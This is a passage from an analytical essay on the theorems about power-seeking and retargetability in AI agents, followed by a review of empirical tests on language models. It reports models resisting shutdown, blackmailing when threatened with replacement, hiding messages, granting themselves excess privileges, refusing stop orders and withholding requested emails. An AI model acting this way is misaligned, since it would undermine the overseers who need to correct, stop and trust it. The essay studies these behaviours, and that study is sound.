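Turner had doubts about maximisers before he published the retargetability result. In September 2021 he said on the podcast AXRP that objective maximisation seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a transformative AI. He based this view partly on the theorems, so he still regarded them as a guide to what a badly designed AI would do.

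Turner also defended the study of optimal policies against a critic in an online exchange. The critic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation, making it more like a cheat sheet than skill. The critic added that neural networks might readily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan, in which case training on almost any reward function would produce agents without convergent subgoals. Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start if one then adds the differences that matter.

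He later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been "very right" and that not listening had been a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of his work. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function over their own model of the world.

His announcement of the retargetability paper, which the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2022, is similarly mixed. He wrote that the earlier paper on optimal policies mistakenly treats reward as the optimisation target "super strongly", and that the new one does so less. He called the optimal-policy setting a red herring for alignment and added disclaimers to the earlier paper. By then he was more excited about shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many motivations that different situations activate, and he worried that publishing the result would encourage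 misguided ideas about utility maximisation. But he still found the theory beautiful, and he thought the newer paper had a real chance of applying to realistic agents.

His general outlook changed more. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which began as a retreat memo, he wrote that the alignment field rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas". He focused on counting arguments for deceptive alignment, which hold that training will probably produce an AI that only pretends to share its designers' aims, because there are more such AIs than honest ones. By September 2024, in contrast to the forecast in his dissertation, he no longer felt "that doomy" about the technical problem of alignment and thought that most of the remaining risk came from misuse. The proofs have not changed, but Turner has changed his mind about which agents they describe.

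### What would the targeting parameter be in a language model?

Chatbot developers pretrain a network to predict a huge body of text, fine-tune it on examples and rewards, and release it to users who write prompts. Each stage has an input that changes what the model does, and any of these inputs could serve as the targeting parameter.

In pretraining, the input is the training text. As with the Pac-Man agent that learns by imitation, relabelling outcomes in the data would redirect the model. But in the relabelled data, people would write about death the way they now write about fruit. No developer will train on such data, and we already know which text the model saw.

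Fine-tuning is closer to Turner's criterion, since its input can be a reward function, but it starts from a network that already has habits. One common method penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained version. Under a standard penalty of strength β, the best policy picks outcome *x* with probability proportional to *b*(*x*)e^(*u*(*x*)/β), where *b*(*x*) is the pretrained model's probability of *x* and *u*(*x*) is its reward. Let the pretrained model choose the ghost, standing for accepting shutdown, 90% of the time and each fruit 5% of the time. The six arrangements of the rewards 10, 5 and 0 then come out as follows:

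| Penalty β | Arrangements favouring ghost | Arrangements favouring fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a strong penalty, the model accepts shutdown whatever the rewards are, but if the penalty is weak, the rewards outweigh the bias from pretraining and the two-to-one majority returns. Pretraining could also bias the model towards survival, since human writing has many characters who want to go on living, and a model with that bias would still favour survival after light fine-tuning. The count of reward functions therefore doesn't tell us whether a trained model will favour survival unless we also know what bias pretraining left and how far fine-tuning moved the model from it.

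Prompting is the easiest way to redirect a model. A capable assistant will fetch the cherry or the apple depending on which it is asked for, and most such errands require it to keep running until it has finished. Gunter and colleagues note that a language model inside a planning program may reason that continuing to run is the best way to ensure its task gets done. But the person who writes the prompt chooses which goal in the orbit the model is given, and can also add an instruction to stop on request. If fine-tuning has taught the model to obey that instruction whatever the errand, changing the goal can't make it resist a stop request.

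Turner expects the most impactful AIs to be language models with tools and supporting software, and the models themselves to be more like tools than agents. He sees no good evidence that such models will become an existential risk without someone prompting them towards a large-scale task.

Gunter and colleagues also prove a result that needs no targeting parameter. They treat a finished language model as a fixed policy. Its states consist of its internal representations of the text so far and facts about the world that it can't observe, and its actions are the tokens it can emit. Because the model's output changes only gradually as those representations change, they can bound how much its probability of shutting down falls when the inputs in deployment differ slightly from those in testing. The result allows for a small chance of failure, which suits a model that gives almost every token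 some probability. As with their other theorem, the permitted difference between testing and deployment may be impractically small, and the model may still resist for a while before it shuts down.

In recent philosophical work, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also concludes that technical assumptions about how a system is built may play a major role in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed. It raises doubts about whether language models would acquire unintended goals through mis-specified rewards or through goal misgeneralisation, as happened with the CoinRun agent. *The Veto Variable*, which is more sympathetic to the theorems, leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown internally as a cost at all.

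## Does "most of an orbit" tell us what training is likely to produce?

Every count so far weights all members of an orbit equally (the counting measure). Turner and colleagues point out the weakness of this in a footnote to their definition of "most", where they note that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

They return to the point in their closing discussion. If we knew nothing about where a reward function came from, they say, we should expect it to favour power-seeking in the environments their theorems cover. They acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply in one sentence that it may still be hard to specify members of the orbit that don't give the agent bad incentives.

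Turner was just as open about this when he announced the result in 2021. He illustrated it with a cartoon of a blindfolded robot at a wheel of fortune, on which ten of the twelve reward functions are on fire, and then wrote that designers don't really choose goals this way. He also compared the theorem to Minesweeper, a computer game in which the player clicks on tiles and loses by clicking on a hidden mine. A player who knows only that at least half the tiles hide mines can still hope that all the mines are on the right and click on the left. The 2021 theorem is more like knowing that, of any tile and its reflection across the board's diagonal, at least one hides a mine. That rules out a completely safe left half, but it doesn't tell the player which tile of a pair to avoid, and a player with some other clue about the board might still click safely every time.

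Turner also stated the result in terms of beliefs, saying that in a range of situations, most beliefs we could have about an agent's goal make power-seeking likely. This version still has the problem of weights, because "most beliefs" gives equal weight to every permuted belief. For example, the earlier belief gave the Pac-Man utilities (10, 5, 0) a probability of 95% and so made the ghost best with probability 96%. Its orbit has six members, each with the 95% on a different arrangement of the utilities, and four of the six favour a fruit. Someone with good reasons for the original belief has no reason to drop it just because four permuted versions, which nobody holds, favour a fruit.

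### What is left when the weights are unequal

A small change to the counting proof covers unequal weights. Let *w*(θ) be the probability that training produces the goal θ, given that it produces some member of θ's orbit. Suppose that whenever θ favours the smaller set *A*, each of its *n* permuted versions is at least *e* times as probable as θ:

$$w(\phi_i\cdot\theta)\;\ge\; e\,w(\theta)\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

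Let *W_A* be the total probability of the members that strictly favour *A*, and *W_B* the total for those that strictly favour *B*. Each permutation sends the members that favour *A* to different members that favour *B*, whose total probability is at least *eW_A*. The *n* sets of results don't overlap, so *W_B* ≥ *neW_A*. Since *W_A* and *W_B* add up to at most 1,

$$W_A\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+ne}.$$

With *e* = 1 this is the familiar 1/(*n*+1). For *n* = 1,000 it gives:

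| Least relative weight *e* of a permuted version | Most probability that goals favouring *A* can have |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |

So equal weights are not essential. If the permuted versions are a hundred times less likely than the original, a thousandfold majority still keeps the probability of goals that favour *A* below a tenth. If they are ten thousand times less likely, the same majority guarantees almost nothing. In the Pac-Man case with the 95% goal, *n* is 2 and *e* is 1/95, so the bound is 97.9%, just above the true 96%.

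The same substitution works for Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about goals that fit the training data. With four suitable recurrent states, their limit of 20% of the goals in each orbit becomes a probability of at most 20% if training picks evenly among the compatible goals. If the swapped goals can be up to ten times less likely, the limit is 71%, and if they are at least five times as likely, it is under 5%.

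The proof uses the sum of the *n* permuted versions' weights relative to the original, so the versions don't all need the same weight. One very likely version can make up for many unlikely ones.

### How hard is it to specify a harmless goal?

Turner and colleagues answer their own concession with a claim about *e*. If designers often miss the goal they aim for, some of the probability goes to other members of the orbit, most of which favour keeping options open. Turner suggested in a footnote that we can often think of a permutation as a way for a designer to get the reward wrong.

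How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms where the robot can stay, plus Off, and the designer gives Off the highest of 1,001 different rewards. Suppose also that each mistake swaps the rewards of two places chosen at random. Only 1,000 of the 500,500 possible pairs include Off, so a single swap leaves Off with the highest reward 99.8% of the time.

| Random exchanges | Chance that Off still has the highest reward |
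|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| Complete reshuffle | 0.1% |

The orbit is the same in every row, but the theorem describes the bottom row. A designer who makes a few slips of this kind corresponds to a row near the top.

Real mistakes in a reward function seldom swap rewards between states at random. If an engineer rewards a cleaning robot for how little dirt its camera detects, that one mistake raises the reward of every state in which something covers the lens. Such a mistake can change what the robot does far more than a hundred random swaps would. It can also have no effect on whether the robot avoids shutdown. Counting permutations doesn't distinguish these cases.

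The concession also leaves out a consideration in Turner's favour. Nobody has much use for a robot whose best outcome is being off. A designer who wants books fetched will give the highest reward to some state that the robot can reach only by staying on, so for the narrow question of survival, *e* may well be above 1 and equal weights may understate the tendency. But the designer would also like the robot to stop when someone asks, and in a model that has no state for "someone has asked", no member of the orbit describes that robot.

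### Simplicity priors

Much of the discussion of unequal weights has been about simplicity. In an online exchange, a critic told Turner that results about "most reward functions" would matter to him if someone drew a reward function uniformly from all possible ones, but that we should expect goals with short descriptions to be more likely. Turner answered that one can also calculate POWER and the probability of optimality under a simplicity prior, and that they would then show whatever tendency exists under it.

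The standard way to make "short description" exact is to fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a reward function is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on that machine. A simplicity prior gives a function of complexity *K* a weight of about 2^−*K*, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Turner used the symmetries to prove a bound for such priors. Suppose a program outputs a reward function for which shutdown is best. If we add instructions that exchange the rewards of Off and the Library, the program outputs a function for which staying on is best. If the extra instructions take *k* bits, the new function has at least about 2^−*k* times the weight of the old one. Different functions stay different after the exchange, so the functions that favour staying on have at least about 2^−*k* times the total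 weight of those that favour shutdown. In the notation above, *n* = 1 and *e* ≈ 2^−*k*.

This shows that not all reasonably simple goals are harmless, but a lower bound of 2^−*k* is weak. At 15 extra bits, the functions that favour staying on might have only 1/32,768 of the weight of the others. Turner agreed that the bound looked weak, but wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if it were too low by at least several orders of magnitude, partly because many permutations would work and each adds some weight.

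He also had to correct his first version's claim that the constant *k* doesn't depend on the environment. The extra instructions search for an exchange that works in the given environment, so they need a description of it, which adds bits. The bound is therefore weaker for more complicated environments. Rohin Shah had made a related claim, that each harmless function has *N* power-seeking counterparts that are all only slightly more complex. A critic replied that specifying one of *N* counterparts takes about log₂ *N* bits, which cuts each one's weight by a factor of about *N* and cancels the gain from having *N* of them. Shah accepted this, and he withdrew the claim when the critic added that describing even a very simple environment could take well over 100 bits. He still thought similar results were likely in practice, with a weaker effect.

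The critic's point about log₂ *N* holds generally. Suppose there are 1,000 suitable exchanges. Specifying one takes about ten bits, so each permuted function is guaranteed only 2^−10, or 1/1,024, of the original's weight. Then *ne* is about 0.98 and the bound on *W_A* is 50.6%, so the ten bits roughly cancel the thousandfold majority.

Using shorter names for some exchanges doesn't get around this. For the machine to know where the name ends and the rest of the program starts, no name can be the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a basic result in coding theory, then limits the lengths *k*₁, *k*₂, … of the names:

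$$\sum_i 2^{-k_i}\;\le\;1.$$

The left-hand side is the total relative weight that the exchanges guarantee, apart from a constant factor for the instructions that carry out an exchange. The total therefore stays below a constant however many exchanges there are. Under a simplicity prior, a million symmetries guarantee no more than one symmetry with a very short name. This is why Turner's hope that the number of permutations would add up to a large guarantee fails.

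His guess may still be right, because the limit applies only to what this method of proof can guarantee. The permuted function may have a short program that doesn't go through the original. For example, "reward 1 in room 417 and 0 elsewhere" is not much longer than "reward 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere", and it can be written directly, without starting from the second and swapping the two states.

To see how much depends on the language, suppose that every goal has the form "be in place *X*", that there are again 1,000 rooms and Off, and that only the length of the place's name matters:

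| Length of the name "Off" | Length of each room's name | Share of the weight on Off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 1 bit | 11 bits | 50.6% |
| 1 bit | 21 bits | 99.9% |

All three languages can express the same goals. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* proves the general fact, using a model in which training leaves an agent with some value function that passes a test and that may be catastrophic. One can build a universal machine that reserves its shortest programs for a chosen function and runs everything else after a longer prefix. Depending on the function chosen, the probability of catastrophe can be as close to 1 or to 0 as one likes, as long as at least one catastrophic and one non-catastrophic function pass the test. For example, if a machine outputs the chosen function unless its program begins with ten zeros, that function has at least 99.9% of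 the weight.

Changing the machine alters every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the usual defence of the measure, but a difference of twenty bits changes a probability under a simplicity prior by a factor of about a million. The post concludes that a useful bound would need a machine that matches the biases of the actual training process, which it calls easier said than done. A reader commented that it isn't clear why one would use a simplicity prior for learned values at all, since a function learned from a massive amount of data might be about as complex as the data.

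One commenter tried to draw a stronger conclusion from Turner's theorem. Suppose the simplest function is 20 bits simpler than the simplest one that matches what people want, and that an exchange adds 15 bits. Then some power-seeking function is 5 bits simpler than any function that matches what people want, and so about 32 times as likely. Turner liked the idea but pointed out that the simplest function is probably the constant one, which makes every action optimal and stays the same under every exchange. The argument has to start instead from the simplest function under which some actions are better than others, and nobody knows how many bits separate that function from a good goal in a language that suits real training.

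### The no-free-lunch theorems

Equal weighting within orbits also appears in earlier work outside AI safety. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all search algorithms that never check the same place twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The orbit of (1, 0, 0) illustrates why. A program has to find the state with reward 1 by checking one state at a time. Whatever order it uses, it succeeds on the first check for one member of the orbit, on the second for another and on the third for the last, so the average is always two checks.

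In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all algorithms do equally well across a set of equally likely problems, on every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Such a set contains every permuted version of each of its members, so it consists of whole orbits. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint extended the result to problems with unequal probabilities, showing that all algorithms then do equally well on every measure only if the problems within each orbit are equally likely.

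That condition is the counting measure, which gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Wherever one learning algorithm reliably does better than another, the problems can't be weighted that way. Photographs, for example, are not arbitrary arrangements of pixels, and a program that relies on neighbouring pixels being similar does better than one that doesn't. Machine learning depends on such regularities, which is a reason to be suspicious of any argument about what it produces that ignores them.

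The comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems is limited because those theorems are about the problems an algorithm faces, while Turner's orbits are about the goals an agent ends up with. Knowing that some problems have more weight than others doesn't tell us which goals have more weight. The counting theorem also needs less symmetry than the no-free-lunch theorems. Turner and Tadepalli require only that the set of goals contain the *n* swapped versions of each member that favours *A*.

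Igel and Toussaint also showed that sets closed under permutation are extremely rare, and a small count shows how different the two requirements are. Let there be three outcomes (ghost, cherry and apple), with utilities of 0 or 1, or of 0, 1 or 2:

| Possible utilities | Number of utility functions | Share of sets that are closed under permutation | Share of sets that meet Turner and Tadepalli's requirement for two swaps |
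|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | 5.9% | 62% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 27 | 0.0008% | 9.5% |

Both shares fall quickly as the problem grows. But these percentages come from giving every set of functions equal weight, and sets of goals aren't chosen at random either. Igel and Toussaint's more persuasive reason is that ordinary structure breaks the symmetry. For example, if we only consider functions that don't jump sharply between neighbouring states, shuffling the states can produce a function outside that set.

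### Counting arguments and the principle of indifference

The dispute over equal weights became much more prominent in 2024, when Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They attacked the counting argument for deceptive alignment, a related subject, and Turner also came to reject that argument. Their objection bears on Turner's theorems at the step from a count to a probability.

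They argued that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs and then has to label ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label them, and only one is right. A network large enough to memorise its training examples could fit them all and still give any of the 1,024 answers. If all 1,024 were equally likely, the network would make at least one mistake 99.9% of the time and would get half the labels right on average. Real networks often do very well on photographs they haven't seen. So counting the functions that fit the training data is a bad guide to which one training finds.

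Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. Philosophers have long objected that the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In Pac-Man, for example, the ghost gets a probability of 1/3 if we count the two fruits separately and 1/2 if we count them as one possibility.

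Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the comparison with photographs should count the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, not the functions themselves. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. In a toy example, a network has 30 adjustable bits. The true rule for cats and dogs fixes 10 of them and leaves the other 20 free, so 1,048,576 settings produce it. Each of the 1,023 wrong labellings needs a special exception and fixes all 30 bits, so only one setting produces it. If we pick at random, with equal probability, from the settings that fit the training data, we get the right rule 99.9% of the time, so counting settings would lead us to expect the network to generalise.

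Hubinger's reply defends counting against the objection about photographs, but it also changes what we can infer from an orbit. In the toy network, the wrong labellings outnumber the right one by 1,023 to 1, but each has about a millionth of its weight. Together they have only about a thousandth of its weight (*ne* is about 0.001), even though they are the majority of functions. Similarly, whether the majority of goals that favour staying on also has most of the weight depends on how many settings of a real network produce each goal. Training also doesn't draw settings evenly. It starts from some initial settings and changes them step by step.

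*Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on deceptive AIs, distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, and half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" takes about one bit to establish, while "a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. The first hypothesis is in a sense simpler, but only because it covers more people, and Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses which are simpler by some independent standard are more likely to be true.

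In the building with 1,000 rooms, the claim that the robot's goal favours staying on is trivially simple. It is true of 1,000 arrangements out of every 1,001, so it takes about 0.001 bits to specify, while the claim that the goal favours shutdown takes about ten bits. These figures are the same count written as logarithms, and they assume that every arrangement has equal weight. A separate argument from Occam's razor would have to show that goals which favour staying on have shorter descriptions in the relevant language. It's easy to confuse the two arguments and count the same consideration twice.

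Carlsmith separates a strict counting argument, which rests on equal probabilities, from a "hazy" one, which he relies on. The hazy argument is only that so many goals would lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously until we know more. A hazy version of Turner's argument would be that most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on, that we can't rule out most of them, and that designers should therefore not assume a harmless result. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't give a probability that training will produce power-seeking.

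The principle of indifference is sometimes reasonable. If we can't tell two outcomes apart in any way that bears on the question, swapping them leaves our knowledge unchanged, and it would be odd to give them different probabilities. For a robot whose reward differs among a thousand identical rooms, equal weights on the rooms seem right. But we know a great deal that distinguishes shutdown from any of those rooms, because people write about it, engineers test for it and companies train their models on how to respond to it. The symmetry that would justify equal weights therefore doesn't hold for shutdown, which is the case the conclusion is about. What we know about shutdown could raise or lower the probability that an agent resists it.

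### Putting probabilities on desires directly

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow does not use orbits in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asks what a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent would probably choose if its desires were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. He states this equal treatment of outcomes as a premise, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a result.

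Even with that premise, Gallow finds that such an agent has only three tendencies: to favour choices that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to favour choices that give it more choices later. He finds no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list of useful means, such as acquiring resources or improving itself. He concludes that these three tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

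The bias against options with random outcomes can favour shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which has one certain outcome, or choose one of two coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own. Let the utilities of the five outcomes be independent draws from the same bell curve. The value of a coin toss is the average of two draws, so it varies less than a single draw, and extreme values are more common for shutdown. Shutdown is therefore the best option 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for each coin toss, though it is also more often the worst. The same effect made shutdown win 14 arrangements to 10 in the building where the robot could get stuck in the Hall.

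Keeping one's desires is useful for a different reason, which doesn't depend much on the draw. Suppose the agent will later choose between two outcomes that it now values at 0.9 and 0.4. If it keeps its desires, it will get 0.9. If its desires are replaced with unrelated ones, it is equally likely to pick either outcome, so it can expect 0.65 as judged by its current desires. Keeping its desires is better in this way whenever it values the two outcomes differently.

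Turner's theorems are about the third tendency, and the two approaches agree on it. Gallow assumes that the draw favours no outcome, which is the special case in which the "most" relation gives an inequality between probabilities.

Beal and Smith, who studied computer chess, assigned goals at random by replacing a chess program's judgement of each position with a random number. They then had the program play against itself at different search depths, and versions that searched deeper consistently beat those that searched less deeply. The deeper versions tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more available moves afterwards, which is an advantage in chess. They did so because a line of play with many continuations is more likely to contain one with a very high random number. (The best of 30 random numbers beats the best of 20 others 60% of the time.) The tendency therefore appears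 when goals are drawn at random, as the mathematics predicts, but nobody trains a chess program or a chatbot to pursue random goals.

Gallow also separates the claim that some means are useful for most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would pursue them. Turner's theorems partly merge the two claims because they concern optimal agents, which always take the best option. But the usefulness of a means may be only one consideration among several. In the coin-toss example, an advantage from keeping options open could outweigh the leaning towards certainty or be outweighed by it, depending on the numbers.

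### What proofs can settle and what they can't

Several of these disagreements were mathematical, and the participants have settled them or could. Turner's constant did depend on the environment. Under a simplicity prior, adding symmetries does not strengthen the guarantee beyond a fixed limit. A theorem establishes which sets of functions have the no-free-lunch property. Nobody in the exchange with Turner disputed that a majority of each orbit favours the larger set when the conditions hold, and Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't apply to that claim either.

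The size of *e* is an empirical question, and so is whether a trained network has anything that a reward function describes well. Hubinger, Belrose and Pope could accept every proof and still disagree about both. For a particular training process, one could get some evidence by repeating the training many times with different random starting parameters and putting the finished agents in a situation that training never included. If some runs accept shutdown and others avoid it, the training data don't determine which an agent will do, and the weights on different goals are at least comparable. If a thousand runs all accept shutdown, we can be 95% confident that the rate of avoidance in that situation is below about 0.3%, however many compatible reward functions favour staying on.

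## What do tests on trained systems show?

Turner wrote that his training criterion could be tested in a simulator. If swapping the rewards doesn't redirect the trained agents, he wrote, then any power-seeking that appears comes from something other than retargetability in training. He cautioned that trained policies could pretend to be hard to redirect so that people would be more willing to deploy one of them. He also thought it would be a warning sign if a training process became easy to retarget in the real world over longer and longer tasks.

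There doesn't appear to be a published test of this kind on a trained neural network, though several studies come close in one respect or another.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test keeps the training or prompting process fixed and changes only the objective. The objectives must include permuted versions of one another, so some must make shutdown the best result. Researchers train or prompt the system enough times under each objective to see which result it favours, then count how many objectives lead to each result.

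Suppose a robot can end up in Off, the Library or the Workshop, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six arrangements. With 100 training runs for each, a 60–40 split is just distinguishable from an even one, so 600 runs would do. Three of the possible results are:

| What the trained robot does | Off has the 10 (2 arrangements) | A room has the 10 (4 arrangements) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes where the reward is | Off | A room |
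| Accepts shutdown out of habit | Off | Off |
| Stays on out of habit | A room | A room |

The counting theorem explains the pattern in the top row. The bottom row also satisfies the "most" relation, but symmetry doesn't explain why, because this robot stays on even when its reward favours shutdown. The two rows differ only in the arrangements where Off has the highest reward. An experiment that leaves those out can't show whether a robot stays on for the sake of its task or would stay on whatever its task was.

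A version for language models would state the rewards in a prompt. Four possible results allow 24 arrangements of the rewards, so collecting 100 answers to each from 23 models would produce 55,200 answers. That is less than a tenth of what the largest study described below collected, so cost isn't the obstacle. The test still wouldn't show how likely people or training processes are to produce each objective.

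### Small worlds

Turner's three-action learner fits the design almost completely, because its three reward functions form a whole orbit. But it's a calculation about a table of three numbers. It has no neural network, no outcome that represents shutdown and no situation held out from training.

Edouard Harris and colleagues simulated POWER in gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells where an agent can stay put or move to an open neighbouring cell. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed the optimal behaviour for each draw. The centre of a three-by-three grid has more POWER than a corner, and the junctions of a maze have more than its dead ends.

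For an agent that cares only about the next step, the best-of-*n* formula from the robot example gives the POWER of each cell. The agent can choose from five cells at the centre (counting the one it is in) and three at a corner, so POWER is 5/6 at the centre and 3/4 at a corner. In the maze, POWER is 4/5 at a three-way junction, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end.

With a discount rate of 0.99, POWER concentrated on a few central cells, both in the maze and in a grid of 220 cells. The heat maps can be misleading here because each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its own highest. In the three-by-three grid, the centre's lead in POWER over a corner is about 0.08 for the short-sighted agent but less than 0.01 at this discount rate, because a patient agent can walk to the best cell from anywhere.

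They also simulated a human and a more capable AI sharing a grid. In the settings they tried, agents whose final goals didn't compete still tended, on average, to compete over states that were useful for reaching those goals. Harris and colleagues called this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. That seems too strong, because their agents don't learn. Each one plays optimally for a random table of rewards. The single-agent grid also has no Off cell, and an agent can undo every move. When every move is reversible, Turner's theorems about long-run reward show no tendency to seek power. The simulations show that POWER behaves as intuition suggests, but they don't measure what share of trained agents would avoid shutdown.

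### Giving language models different goals

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for power-seeking weak, and suggested that the behaviour might require more goal-directedness or capability than models then had. One researcher it quoted thought that flattering users could count as power-seeking, because it builds influence over them, but that it was probably just a habit that training had reinforced. Researchers have since run many experiments on more capable models.

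The largest of them is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers placed 23 language models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples. Each workplace gives the model a chance to do something its users would object to, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. They independently varied 12 features of the scenario, including whether the prompt states a goal, whether the company's plans conflict with that goal, whether the AI faces replacement, and whether the objectionable action would work.

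Stating a goal and adding a conflict both made misbehaviour more common, and when these changes had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects. Whether the action would work made little difference, which fits poorly with an instrumental explanation. An agent that hides a message to avoid being replaced has no reason to hide it if the message will get through anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the misbehaviour. They caution that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while the threats and conflicts could take up several paragraphs. They also don't know what the models believed.

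Järviniemi and colleagues took their eight goals from a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail. The goals look like four opposed pairs: America and global, ethical and pragmatic, acceleration and safety, individualism and collectivism. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a set of permuted goals. If the experimenters swapped the members of a pair in both the AI's instructions and the company's plans, the conflict would be the same with different labels. A model whose behaviour didn't depend on the labels would then misbehave exactly as often. The study's statistical model only distinguishes a stated goal from no stated goal, but the transcripts are public, so someone could check whether the tested models behave this way.

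Those goals still can't substitute for an orbit, because none of them makes being replaced the best result. They all belong in the right-hand column of the robot's table, which leaves the other column empty.

The absolute rates are even less useful for estimating a share. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour at first, and they altered the scenes until some appeared. Even then, Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in only two of the 11 workplaces and GPT-5 in only one, in 678 of 2,248 samples. The researchers say some of those cases may come from confusion about the task. In another workplace, misbehaving means not sending an email that the user asked for, and recent Claude models often held it back to ask for clarification. These models also often remarked that they seemed to be in a test.

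Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, let models act more on their own initiative. They had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks per session and ten sessions under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. A judge model looked for actions beyond what the task needed, such as a model giving itself unrestricted access while setting up an account for someone else. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. When the prompts told a model to acquire privileges and ignore attempts to stop it, the judge flagged every run. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, so the number the judge missed is unknown.

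In some sessions the prompt warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. With this threat alone, the judge flagged 7 tasks out of 700, compared with 14 when there was no threat. The difference is too small to mean much, but if models misbehaved to survive, one would expect more flagged tasks under the threat. When its pass rate was 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and gave the threshold as its reason. Since the model had to do the work well to survive, this behaviour fits a wish to survive and a wish to do well equally.

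The models resisted stop orders far more often. Part-way through a session, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task. The alert included a code from the model's original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60–70%. Azarm and colleagues record these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user message. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. A model trained to distrust suspicious messages would refuse whatever its task was, so caution about impostors could produce the bottom row of the robot's table.

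Every session used the same ten tasks in the same order. The 2,800 results therefore measure behaviour fairly precisely under ten objectives, all of which need a working computer and a model to run it. They are weak evidence about behaviour under the thousands of other objectives someone might set.

Some evidence comes from outside planned experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Such incidents show that agents can take drastic steps nobody asked for, but they don't show how many objectives would lead agents to do so.

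### When the prompt settles the matter

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with their own shutdown while they had a task to finish. A Google DeepMind team ran its own tests in the same environment and offered a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, the model was trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. When the team's prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When the prompt asked for shutdown only after the task was finished, the models always complied.

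Critics replied in online discussion that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, and that the instrumental argument predicts that a system will resist shutdown to finish a task. They argued that fixing one case by adding a sentence shows only that current models prioritize instructions over finishing the task. Another participant answered that this may be a good reason to keep believing in instrumental convergence, but that it doesn't make the experiment further evidence for a general survival drive.

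Both sides are partly right, and they are arguing about different rows of the robot's table. The DeepMind results count against the bottom row, since a model with a fixed habit of staying on would resist shutdown whatever the prompt said. They fit the top row, in which the model stays on when its instructions seem to require it. But they come from two or three wordings of one objective, and a count over objectives requires testing many objectives. One commenter suggested a sharper experiment, in which the shutdown order would conflict with a motive created by fine-tuning instead of with another instruction.

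Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how far a prompt can push a model in either direction. He used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025 in a paper on whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. To each one Hoscilowicz added a short ending. One version urged the model to preserve its ability to act and finish its objective without interruption, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and the like. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then labelled one answer per prompt from six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3:

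| Qwen3 model | Flagged when the ending urges the behaviour | Flagged when the ending forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
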